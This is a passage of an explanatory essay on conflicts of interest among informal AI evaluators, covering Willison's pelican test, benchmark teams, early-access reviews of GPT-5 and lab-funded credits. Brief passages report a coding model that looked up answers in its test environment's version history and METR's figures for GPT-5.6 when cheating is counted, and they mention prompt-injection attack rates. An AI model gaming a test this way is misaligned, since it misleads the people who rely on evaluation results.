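# Independence and conflicts of interest among informal AI evaluators

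## Who are the informal evaluators of AI models, and why does their independence matter?

Informal evaluators are people and small teams who publish tests or reviews of AI models without a mandate from a regulator or an audit contract. Some write newsletters or make videos, some put the same unusual question to every new model, and a few run scoreboards that AI companies quote in their advertising. They evaluate models from labs, the companies that develop and sell them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many also receive benefits from those labs, such as early access to models, free usage or sometimes a job. These benefits raise the question of how far readers can trust the evaluators' verdicts, which is an old question in journalism and finance but a fairly new one in AI evaluation.

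A lab usually publishes scores when it releases a model, most of them from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide its content into the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that combines the marks into one number. A leaderboard ranks models by these numbers. Ranking first is financially valuable because it can attract attention and investment.

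Buyers and journalists want results from someone other than the seller because the seller chooses which results to publish. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports findings on this from the research organisation Epoch AI. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one model scored between 74 and 80 percent depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real software bugs, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and steers it through the task) shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A lab can therefore get a flattering score without dishonesty by trying several reasonable set-ups and publishing the best result, and customers learn what the other set-ups give only if somebody else runs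 them.

### Three groups

The first group is made up of individuals who are each known for a particular test. Since October 2024, Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, has asked each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

A second group consists of reviewers who use a model for some hours or days and publish their first impressions. One is Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers most large releases. In his review of a Google model from February 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, he acknowledged the high scores and then reported that most people who briefly tried the model had reacted with "It's a Gemini model." Such reviews give readers information that scores don't contain, but readers have to take the reviewer's word for it.

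The third group is small teams that run benchmarks. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines other tests into a single score for each model. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) released on October 27, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Private questions or withheld answers, which labs cannot easily train for, make up 60 percent of the index.

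The choice of tests in such an index can greatly affect how models compare. Four days before the change, Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, at 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Under the new version, Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Kimi fell to 46. The new tests may well be better, but the choice of tests decided whether a Chinese model looked nearly level with the best American one or far behind it. Readers can't be sure that whoever makes that choice has no stake in the result, so they have to hope so.

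Some of these teams have become companies. The home page of Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, has the heading "Independent analysis of AI" and also advertises a product for building custom benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of cyber-defence skills with four industry partners, including IBM and Nvidia, which both release their own AI models. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, also began as a university project and became a company. Hobbyists who turn professional in this way gain the resources to test properly, but they also take on customers.

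Some professional evaluators, such as METR, assess models for risk under agreements with labs or governments. These agreements can give them access that ordinary customers lack, but can also come with conditions. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A contract therefore does not by itself make an evaluator more independent than a blogger who pays for ordinary access, and may make it less so.

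### The pelican test

Willison's test is the simplest of the informal methods to describe, and it shows most of their strengths and weaknesses. It starts with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle." SVG, short for Scalable Vector Graphics, is a text-based picture format. The file lists shapes, coordinates and colours, which a browser turns into an image. A model that produces only text can therefore draw, provided its code puts parts such as wheels and beaks in the right places.

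Willison sends the line to the model, often with a command-line tool he wrote himself, and usually once for each reasoning level (the levels set how much work the model does before it answers). He generally sends no follow-up. He judges the drawing by eye, checking whether the bicycle frame is the right shape, whether the feet are on the pedals with a leg on either side of the frame, and whether the bird has a proper pouch. He publishes the picture with a sentence or two of comment, often with the transcript and the price. The October 2026 entries in his blog's *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* feed include a drawing by Google's Gemini 4 Argon that cost him about 17 cents. He praised its accurate frame and "somewhat fierce expression."

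Willison doesn't normally score the drawings, but he tried in 2025, when he had about thirty. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress* recounts that he ran 500 head-to-head comparisons, had an OpenAI model pick the better picture in each for a total of 18 cents, and turned the results into a chess-style ranking.

He picked the subject because pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and because pelicans cannot ride bicycles, so a model has no obvious picture to copy. The method's main strength is that readers can see the evidence themselves. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can use the same picture to dispute it, or repeat the test for very little money.

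It is much less clear whether a model that draws a good pelican riding a bicycle is also good at other tasks. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican...*, calls the benchmark a joke about how absurd it is to compare these models at all. Even so, he adds, the more useful models did mostly draw the better pelicans for about a year and a half. That stopped on April 16, 2026, when a 21-gigabyte Alibaba model running on his laptop beat Anthropic's newest flagship, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Alibaba's model also won a test he had kept in reserve, a flamingo on a unicycle, partly because its code contained the comment "Sunglasses on flamingo!" He did not believe at all that the laptop model was the more capable of the two. In a conference talk a month later, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) said that the pelican had "firmly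 exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark."

Willison's test uses only one drawing per setting, so the results depend a lot on luck. He also runs the prompt himself and judges the drawings by eye, so he knows which model made each one, and any preference he has could affect his judgment. The best models have also become good at the task. By November 2026 he was finding Gemini's pelicans uniformly good, and had added a harder request for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York.

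Readers most often ask whether labs train their models on pelicans. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that a lab would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and see the quality drop. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, though a denial from an interested party is weak evidence. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested Willison's argument. He had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and another model scored the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. If a lab had trained for the pelican on a bicycle, its model should score higher on that combination than its scores for other pelicans and other bicycles would predict. No model did so by more than chance could explain. Across all the models, the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

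The result rules out only a large effect. Castillo's margins of error averaged about 0.6 points, so he would have missed a modest boost. He would also have missed a lab that had trained on SVG drawing in general, which Willison says Google has done. Still, Castillo's check was far more careful than anything Willison had done himself, as Willison readily acknowledged. In a link post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) praised the work and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific."

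### How much weight informal results carry

Even a joke on a blog can need rules about conflicts of interest, because AI labs pay attention to such tests. The clearest examples come from Google. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google advertised better SVG animation. Jeff Dean, who leads the Gemini work, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, followed by a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and several more. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, discussed the video alongside his own warning, three months earlier, that if a model drew an excellent pelican he would test it on all sorts of other creatures and vehicles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began his launch message for the same model with its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from a small non-profit. In November he shared a game, built with a newer Gemini model, in which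 the player explores Google's campus as a pelican on a bike.

A Google slide from November 18, 2026 is better evidence than any of these because it is sales material. Google used it to explain its Gemini 4 range, and Willison reproduced its contents in *161 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*. The slide's table lists a price and a "Quality" figure for each of the three models, and the quality figures are Artificial Analysis index scores (60, 61 and 54). Customers choosing among the models therefore see an outside team's scores where a lab might have put its own.

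The press also relies on informal results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on a Tuesday in November 2026. By Wednesday, Wright (2026) had concluded from the early reviews that the model had failed to impress users. The article, *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, carried the line "The AI influencers aren't happy with OpenAI's new update." Anthropic expected to list its shares the next day. The education company DeepLearning.AI put the Artificial Analysis ranking in the headline of its news item *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

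Early verdicts on AI models can spread before anyone can check them. The Decoder describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model that beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench and drew wide attention for several days. Then a developer noticed that the test environment contained each project's full version history, including future fixes, and that the model had looked up the answers there. Epoch AI also found that hosting companies tend to serve new models worse than established ones, with cut-off answers and wrong settings, so a first-day review may reflect problems with the hosting rather than the model.

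Audience size is harder to measure. Castillo notes that Willison's pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments when a new model is discussed on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. A Dutch rock band put one of the pelicans in a music video in October 2026. These are signs of fame among people who follow AI closely, some of whom choose models for their employers. They do not establish how many readers there are or show that a good or bad review has ever affected sales.

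### Conflict of interest and independence

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics and distinguishes primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose a judgment ought to serve. A doctor's is the patient's health, and an AI model reviewer's is giving readers an accurate account. Secondary interests are everything else the person stands to gain, such as money, access, reputation or a future job. Everyone has them, and most are legitimate. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could unduly influence the judgment.

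A conflict of interest is a position that could affect someone's judgment, and an outsider can establish that it exists without knowing what that person thinks. Bias is a tendency in the judgment itself to favor one side, whatever the source. If the model that marked Castillo's drawings gave higher marks to one lab's style, that would be bias, even though the model had nothing to gain. An error is a wrong result and doesn't require bias. For example, a faulty test environment made IQuest-Coder look better than it was. Corruption is exchanging a judgment for a benefit. A reviewer who takes a fee in return for a promise to call a model the best on the market is corrupt, even if the model is the best.

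An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without giving a biased verdict. Theo Browne, a developer and video maker, had access to GPT-6.2 before its release, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Yet the review he published was the feedback letter he had sent the company, and it complained that the model kept interrupting long jobs to ask about internal details that no user could understand. Bias can also arise without a conflict, as when a programmer who has used one lab's models for years, but has never received anything from it, marks down a rival's model for working differently.

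Willison's posts from 2026 show how little a reader can infer from a tie alone. In *155 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, an earlier state of his archive, he mentions preview access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he found "fast, effective and highly capable," and to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, whose pelican he called a little blocky. He had no early access to Claude Fable 5, which he described as "something of a beast." Three posts are too few to settle whether access makes a reviewer kinder, but readers can see in each case whether he had it, and most rules for handling conflicts begin with that disclosure.

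Independence here means freedom from ties that give the evaluated company influence over what the evaluator tests, concludes or publishes. It overlaps with freedom from conflicts of interest, but an evaluator can have one without the other. If a lab lends a reviewer an unreleased model and insists on approving the text, the review is not independent, even if the reviewer wants nothing from the lab. A reviewer who buys access like everyone else but owns shares in the lab has a conflict of interest, although nobody at the lab influences the review.

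Four kinds of tie between labs and informal evaluators matter most. The first is early access. A reviewer who gets a model before its release, as at OpenAI's preview event for GPT-5, can publish on release day, when interest peaks. The lab decides who gets early access to the next model. The second is gifts and credits (free or discounted usage), which matter because testing can be expensive. Having a model draw a pelican costs cents, but in October 2026 a full run of the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,407 on Gemini 4 Argon and $13,129 on Claude Fable 5.1. Few hobbyists could afford that for every release. The third is funding and custom. OpenAI secretly paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and Truong and colleagues warn that a team that sells access or consulting may shape a test to suit paying clients, perhaps without noticing. The fourth, jobs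 and equity, works more slowly. A tester who hopes to join a lab, or holds a stake in one, gains from its success even if nobody there asks for a favour.

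## How does early access tie a reviewer to a lab?

Early access makes a reviewer dependent on the lab, because only the lab can grant it and the reviewer will want it again for the next model. Readers can easily overlook this tie because it often involves no money.

### From invitation to publication

The lab starts by deciding whom to invite. Readers seldom learn whom it left out, or why.

The reviewer then signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which restricts what they may reveal and can cover even the model's name. When Willison signed one for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, he was still guessing which model he would see. An NDA also keeps testers from asking outsiders to repeat a surprising result, but it need not give the lab any say over the review. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tells readers that he has NDAs with AI labs but takes no money from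 them and does not show them his posts beforehand. A contract that forbade criticism would do far more damage, because testers with bad results would keep quiet and readers would see only good results.

Most early access also comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, usually the moment the lab announces the model. An embargo lets careful reviewers take their time without hasty ones publishing first. But it also means that for the first hours after a launch, nearly everyone with an informed opinion is someone the lab picked.

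The time reviewers get with a model varies widely. Willison used GPT-5 as his everyday model for two weeks before its release. In 2026 Theo Browne had GPT-5.6 for about six weeks and tried it on 67 projects, according to *Burning $200K of GPT-5.6 inference across 67 agentic projects*, YouTube Summaries' condensed account of one of his videos. A reviewer who starts on release day and wants to publish that evening has a few hours.

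Early access gives reviewers extra time and a launch-day audience. An invitation also raises their standing by showing that the lab values their opinion. Some reviewers benefit commercially too. Ben Hylak, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Raindrop, had early access to GPT-5. In his launch-day review, Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, he mentioned that Raindrop had begun offering some customers an agent built on the model that morning. A competitor without early access could only have started building one that day.

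Early access gives the lab reports of faults while it can still fix them, and praise from people whom readers trust more than the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) described a lukewarm reception, but the favourable opinion it quoted came from Willison, who had early access.

### The GPT-5 preview event

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. About two weeks earlier, it invited five developers to its headquarters for a "preview event." Willison was one of them, and he names the others as Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang (swyx). Willison had to sign an NDA and a video release. OpenAI gave all five early access and paid them to spend a couple of hours experimenting with the models while a professional camera crew filmed them. The video appeared on YouTube at the launch, and most of Willison's part in it was about pelicans.

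The five were free to write what they liked afterwards, and several did, but they had appeared in the company's launch material. A reviewer who has looked impressed on camera will find it awkward to write a week later that the model is poor.

According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the week after the launch, Browne loved the model, many users hated it, and people called him a shill. Browne replied in a video that he had been honest, that the GPT-5 then on sale was not the one he had tested, and that taking part in the launch had not affected his view. The blogger thought this last claim was sincere but mistaken, arguing that people who already like a product will like it more after joining its launch. The blogger admitted to the same weakness, having been far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than on an ordinary call. This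 is one writer's experience and doesn't establish what influenced Browne, but it describes a kind of influence that a reviewer could honestly fail to notice.

The wider accusations were harsher and had less evidence behind them. The Week's *GPT-5* quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant on boosters and influencers who would promote OpenAI's products whatever the reality. In *GPT5 is worse than 4.1-mini for text and worse than Sonnet 4*, the forum user hitradostava (2025) attributed the praise from Willison and from the head of Cursor, a coding tool, to OpenAI's "PR machine", and suspected that Cursor had flattered OpenAI to get better prices. Cursor does buy from OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest, but the user offered no evidence that this had changed its verdict. In the same discussion, one person said that GPT-5 had fixed a bug that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had repeatedly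 failed to fix, while another said that GPT-5 had made failing tests worse and Sonnet had repaired them.

### Differences between the tested and the released version

A reviewer can be fair and careful and still describe a product that the public never gets. OpenAI's own account supports part of Browne's defence. On August 8 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (message reproduced in Willison, 2025).

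The autoswitcher, or router, was new. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name, and the router chose either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before it answers, depending on the request. With the router broken, people who asked hard questions could get the fast model's answers and conclude that GPT-5 was bad at hard questions. The host of the podcast ThursdAI got surprisingly poor results in launch week. A week later, in *A week with GPT5, OSS world models, VLMs in OSS, Tiny Gemma* (2025), he attributed them partly to the bug and partly to the router's ordinary behaviour.

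But only ChatGPT used the router. Programmers who used GPT-5 through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model, chose the model and the amount of reasoning themselves, and they made some of the sharpest complaints. The forum user who suspected Cursor had also run GPT-5 on a summarising task at several reasoning settings and found it worse than a small older model. A fault in ChatGPT cannot explain that result. Browne's defence therefore works if he did his early testing in ChatGPT, or if OpenAI changed the model or its settings before release. Otherwise, he and his critics used much the same model and disagreed about its quality.

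Even when the router worked, "GPT-5" was hard to review. Before the launch, Mollick repeatedly asked it to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane. About two times in three, the router classified the request as easy and the system produced a crude picture at once. On the other tries, the model reasoned for six or seven seconds and drew a much better one. Two honest reviewers could have sent the same prompt on the same day and published opposite verdicts. Two days after the release, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with high reasoning but below the older GPT-4.1 with minimal reasoning.

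An early reviewer who saves the prompts and answers from the preview can easily rerun the prompts on release day and tell readers whether the answers have changed. Readers cannot check this themselves because they do not have access to the preview version.

### Early reviews and later reactions

The early-access reviews of GPT-5 varied more than the accusations suggest. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote the warmest, Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review*. He called the model the best learning tool he had and much better than its predecessor o3 on the topics that interest him, and he mentioned no faults. Hylak thought it was the best coding model in the world and the closest thing yet to AGI, an AI with general human-level ability. He also said that it wrote worse than GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and guessed that most non-developers would not appreciate it for months.

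Mollick called GPT-5 "a big deal", but warned in the same review that its switching between models was somewhat arbitrary and that he trusted the weaker ones much less. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it his new favourite model but said it was not a dramatic leap ahead of the others.

Five days after GPT-5's public release, Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that the model had "landed with a thud" despite praise from early testers. VentureBeat described users posting the model's mistakes in simple algebra, and programmers posting tasks at which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better.

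Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* gathers scores of reactions, arranged roughly from positive to negative. He thought the models were good but not great and that OpenAI had botched the launch. Some respondents without announced early access were as pleased as the invited reviewers. Nabeel Qureshi, for example, thought the most expensive version was clearly the smartest model on the market for complex questions. Others, such as the chip analyst Dylan Patel, found GPT-5 disappointing and preferred Claude. Because Mowshowitz picked the reactions by hand, they give a fair idea of the range of opinion but not of how common each view was.

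Within that range, Cowen and Hylak were near the favourable end, while Willison was close to Mowshowitz's conclusion. Mollick had raised the most common complaint before the public could make it. Hylak partly revised his view within days, saying that ChatGPT was "really bad right now," though he still considered GPT-5 a fantastic model inside the right software.

Much of the anger also concerned things that no preview tester could have judged. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, by the journalist Casey Newton, describes how OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT without warning. Some users lost workflows that depended on them, and others grieved for GPT-4o's manner, which one user said had helped with anxiety and depression. By Sunday OpenAI had promised to bring back GPT-4o and raise usage limits. Early reviewers see the model but usually not the prices, usage caps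 and withdrawals of older models that accompany its launch, so the difference between the praise and the complaints in August is a poor measure of how biased the reviewers were.

### Choosing friendly reviewers

A lab can get favourable reviews without influencing anyone, by choosing which reviewers get early access. In a hypothetical group of 100 reviewers, 50 liked the lab's last model and 50 did not. Tastes tend to persist, so 80 percent of those who liked the last model might like the next one, compared with 20 percent of the others. If all 100 got early access, 40 from the first half and 10 from the second would approve, and the reviews would split evenly. If only the first half got it, 80 percent of the reviews would be favourable.

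If the lab invites only the 50 reviewers who liked its last model, and 40 of them approve of the new one, launch-day reviews will be 80 percent favourable, compared with 50 percent if it had invited the full group. The reviewers are all honest, and none was paid or worried about the next invitation, so an investigator who checked each review against the reviewer's real opinion would find nothing wrong.

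The distortion depends on how well past approval predicts future approval. With two equal halves, it equals half the difference between their approval rates, which here is half of 60 points, or 30 points. If both halves were equally likely to enjoy the new model, the lab's choice of whom to invite would cause no distortion. The distortion would be largest for models with a strong character, because people who love or hate one version tend to feel the same about the next.

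This can all happen without a lab intending it. The people it knows best already use its models every day and write about them, and they are also the most likely to accept early access. Mowshowitz notes that Cowen had been a big booster of o1 and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, so it was easy to predict that he would like GPT-5, though his enthusiasm was no less sincere.

The five guests at the preview event are a less clear case. Wang had spent dozens of hours trying to fix a bug with Anthropic's Claude Code before GPT-5 solved it on camera, so he was hardly loyal to OpenAI alone. Willison tests other labs' models too. He doesn't say why OpenAI chose these five, so an outsider can't tell whether it picked them for being friendly to the company or for being well-known developers.

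Readers can partly correct for how a lab selects reviewers by looking up what a reviewer thought of the lab's last few models. If the reviewer praised them all, readers learn little from more praise and much more from disappointment.

### Fear of losing the next invitation

Even if a lab invites critics as readily as admirers, reviewers may write more favorably than they really think because they want to be invited again. The lab doesn't have to threaten anyone. Any reviewer can work out that losing early access means publishing days or weeks behind competitors, after most of the audience has moved on. The effect would show up more in softened or omitted complaints than in false praise, which makes it very hard to detect from the published text.

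Outsiders can check whether critics get invited back. Willison's GPT-5 review criticized OpenAI's section on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI had presented a 56.8 percent success rate for attackers as progress, and it was lower than the rates for the other models in the chart. Willison replied that more than half of the attacks still got through when attackers had up to ten tries, and called the section "pretty weak sauce." In April 2026, Willison (2026) again had preview access, this time to GPT-5.5.

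Wang wrote in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* that Browne "changed tune" about GPT-5 after its release. OpenAI still let him use GPT-5.6 for six weeks the following year. In June 2026 he publicly attacked the way the company was launching that model, but he had GPT-6.2 before its release in November, when he published his list of complaints about it.

So OpenAI tolerates a fair amount of criticism, at least from people with large audiences who also praise it often. This is only partly reassuring, since both men are visible because they kept their access. When a lab quietly drops a lesser-known reviewer, there is no public trace, and the reviewer may never learn whether the cause was a harsh review or a limited number of places. Nvidia's dispute with the video channel Hardware Unboxed is a documented case of open pressure on a graphics-card reviewer.

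### Too little time, and the case for early access

The last problem is haste. Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, says the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out, because the reviewer knows too little about it. The Birchtree post goes further and advises against any confident statement in the first few days, since flagship models regularly look like the new leader until people find their limits.

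The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), says that testing before a release rarely captures a model's full performance, and that finding its limits takes millions of users. Even careful developers cannot replace those users when there are only five of them with two weeks each.

More time with a model doesn't help much if the reviewer keeps using it the same way. After two weeks, Willison wrote that he had not spotted a single hallucination, meaning a confidently stated falsehood about the world. When readers objected, he added that, as an experienced user, he instinctively avoids the requests that tend to produce them, such as asking for citations from a model that can't search the web. His observation was true but misleading for a beginner, and the correction became possible only after he had published and strangers could argue with him.

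The best argument for early access is that it makes release-day reviews less hasty. If labs stopped offering it, people would still publish on release day, but after a few hours of testing instead of two weeks. With GPT-5, they would have spent some of those hours testing with a broken router, and readers would have had almost no independent results to compare with OpenAI's own benchmark scores. Mollick could warn readers about GPT-5's switching between models on the first day because early access had let him repeat the otter prompt many times. Early testers can also report faults before millions of people encounter them, though this helps only if the lab acts on the reports.

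Wang argues that the hostile first reactions to GPT-5 came mostly from people who had not used it for anything real, while those with early access had already adjusted to it. Opinion then turned in the model's favour, as he had expected. He blames the early hostility on social media, where pressure to give loud, instant verdicts rewards quick tests, such as a bouncing ball in a hexagon, over long work in a real codebase.

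This argument has some merit, but the later change of mood doesn't prove it. By then OpenAI had improved its coding software and released a new model, GPT-5-Codex, and Wang lists both among the causes of the change. People may have liked the better product without coming to agree with the early reviewers about the old one. Wang also took part in OpenAI's launch video and had interviewed its president, Greg Brockman, so he has some stake in the early testers having been right.

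### Measuring the effect

A useful study would compare reviewers who had early access with reviewers who didn't, and record what each reviewer had said about the lab's previous model. Both groups would give a verdict at launch, then score the released model again a month later on the same tasks and with the same settings.

Suppose, for example, that the invited reviewers give a model an average of 8 out of 10 at launch and 7 a month later, while the others give it 6 both times. Early access, or something that came with it, may have added a point to the invited reviewers' launch scores. The remaining one-point gap looks like a difference in taste, since it persists after everyone has used the same product for weeks. Both groups' verdicts on the previous model would help to confirm that.

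The missing point could still come from a changed model, the excitement of the event, or caution about the next invitation. Rerunning saved prompts after release would show whether the model had changed. Blind scoring would help with the other two, because a reviewer who doesn't know which lab's model produced an answer can't favour that lab, even unconsciously. The cleanest design would need the lab to choose invitees at random from a list of qualified reviewers, so that only chance determined who was invited.

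The accounts of GPT-5 only partly compare reviewers who had early access with those who did not. Axios compared the early praise with the later complaints, and Mowshowitz sorted reactions by how favourable they were, but neither matched reviewers by access, earlier opinions or version used. Latent Space has described a blind test in which maintainers of open-source projects rated the models' work on their own code. Such a test can show which model is better, but finding out whether early access affected reviews would also require comparing the maintainers' ratings with what the invited reviewers had published.

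Timing makes such a study harder, because a researcher who waits too long for opinions to settle may find that the model is no longer available. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 Pro after about three months and, as Willison (2025) reported, planned to retire it 90 days later.

### Models released only to selected partners

All of this assumes that outsiders eventually get the same model and can contradict the early reviewers, which was not always true in 2026. On June 26 OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, but at the US government's request it initially limited them to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Willison (2026) quoted the announcement, which promised general availability in the coming weeks.

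Browne objected the next day in a video, which YouTube Summaries' *GPT-5.6 launches government-gated, and we can't use it* (2026) condenses. He feared that the launch was the first step toward ending public access to the best models. He also doubted OpenAI's claim that one of the cheaper versions cost half as much as GPT-5.5, because the company's own charts seemed to show about the same cost per task. Ordinarily a few hobbyists would have settled the matter in an afternoon by running some tasks and checking what they were charged.

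The professional evaluator METR did have early access, including to the model's raw reasoning. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Because the scoring rule changes the result so much, other testers should examine its effect on the model itself. During the preview, they had to rely on METR and OpenAI for both figures. A lab may also restrict what a professional evaluator publishes.

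Browne handled the limits of early access well in his GPT-5.6 video. He listed what he had not been able to evaluate, including the two cheaper models, the highest reasoning levels, the prices and usage limits, and the much faster version OpenAI had promised. He recorded the video before reading anyone else's opinion, called it a tour rather than a review, and said the model was weak at designing user interfaces.

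Other labs have restricted access in less obvious ways. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, anyone could try it in Meta's chat service, but Willison (2026) found that the API was only in private preview. A blogger can type a few questions into a chat window, but a benchmark team needs the API because it must send thousands of questions with fixed settings.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Spokes Wiki's *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, which summarises a review by Willison, describes it as equal in ability to a sibling model, Claude Mythos 5, but with much stricter guardrails. A hobbyist can test how Fable 5 behaves, but only someone with access to both models can check whether its underlying ability matches that of Mythos 5.

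## Do free credits, hardware, travel and fees change a verdict?

Labs and hardware makers also give evaluators free usage, computers, flights and fees. The evidence on whether such benefits change verdicts comes mainly from medicine and financial journalism. In those fields, small benefits are often associated with more favorable judgments, but researchers have found it much harder to show that the benefits cause them.

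### Credits for benchmark runs

Willison writes in *About me* that his invitations to preview products from labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral often include free API credits. Such credits matter most to small benchmark teams, whose runs can cost thousands of dollars.

Some small benchmarks disclose who supported which runs. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge of Taiwan, used credits from the Google Developer Expert Program to test four of Google's Gemini models. The team also discloses that the programme recognises one of the team's members. Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing provided chips for the large open models and access to others.

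*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a single-author study of AI agents that work in teams, separates its runs by funding even more finely. The author personally paid for all runs before November 2026, used API credit for that month's runs of Claude models, and kept the outputs of those runs in a separate folder, which outsiders can currently see only on request. The author also declares no relationship with the labs beyond use of their APIs.

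ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has published the most detailed conditions. It accepts cash and credits from labs and names all its donors. It promises that sponsors get no privileged access to its hidden test sets, and that contributions do not affect what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. It also promises never to withhold, edit or delay a result at a sponsor's request. Outsiders can partly check these promises, because they would notice a missing model or a late result, but a sponsor's influence on the design of the next set of puzzles would be much harder to notice.

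Labs usually give credits to a benchmark only once it is fairly popular, according to the Hacker News user ofirpress. A developer who had asked for credits called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since a benchmark can hardly become popular before it has results.

A lab that gives a tester free credits also learns who is testing. Another user in that discussion asked whether labs would then know to take extra care with requests from the tester's account. Shawn Wang, one of the guests at the GPT-5 preview, answered that Anthropic deserved some trust, and that Artificial Analysis also does "mystery shopper" checks, which compare the service evaluators get with what ordinary customers get. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that a lab had favoured a tester's account, but the check is cheap because the tester needs to buy only a small sample of the runs anonymously.

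### A benchmark budget

Suppose a hobbyist writes a benchmark of 500 tasks, and a model produces 20,000 tokens (the word fragments labs charge for) of output on each. One run produces 10 million tokens, which cost $250 at $25 per million. Five runs cost $1,250 per model, or $25,000 for 20 models. The hobbyist also pays for the input and perhaps for a second model to mark the answers.

Testers repeat runs because the same model can do well on one run and badly on the next. *WeirdML*, the developer htihle's benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, normally gives each model five runs per task. Three expensive models (o3-pro, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.5) got only two, and o1-pro was too expensive to include. METR supports the project's API costs. Even when no lab is involved, a shortage of money can limit which models a benchmark tests and how many times.

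Credits from only some labs can lead an evaluator to treat models much less equally. In the invented example, suppose the 20 models come from four labs, five from each, and the hobbyist has $5,000. One lab offers $6,250 in credits, exactly enough for five runs of each of its models. The hobbyist has to pay for runs of the other 15 models. One run of each costs $3,750 and two would cost $7,500, so most of those models get only one run.

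If the hobbyist publishes averages, the extra runs make the favoured lab's scores more reliable but don't raise their expected value. If luck moves the score of a single run by about 2 points (one standard deviation), it moves an average of five runs by only about 0.9 points. The ranking of a rival with only one run therefore depends more on luck.

If the hobbyist publishes each model's best run instead, the favoured lab gains an advantage. Assuming scores vary normally from run to run, the best of five runs is on average about 2.3 points above the model's true mean, while a single run is on average equal to it. That difference could easily reorder a group of closely matched models, even though the hobbyist used the same questions and answer key for all of them.

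Settings can matter even more than the number of runs. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 with reasoning, using 160 million tokens, and 55 without it, using 7.4 million. A tester with free Gemini usage would have had no reason to economise, while one paying for a rival's tokens might well have chosen a cheaper setting.

Credits from only some labs can also determine which models appear in a ranking. A hobbyist who can test one lab's most expensive model, but only the cheap models from the other three, will probably rank that lab first. Readers would assume the ranking compared the best models on the market unless the hobbyist said which were missing.

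The hobbyist can avoid most of this by choosing the number of runs and the settings before seeing any results, and using the same ones for every model. In the example, that means running each of the 20 models once and leaving $5,000 of the lab's credits unspent. Few testers would want to waste those credits, but one who uses them can at least print next to each score the number of runs, the settings and who paid.

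### Hardware and travel

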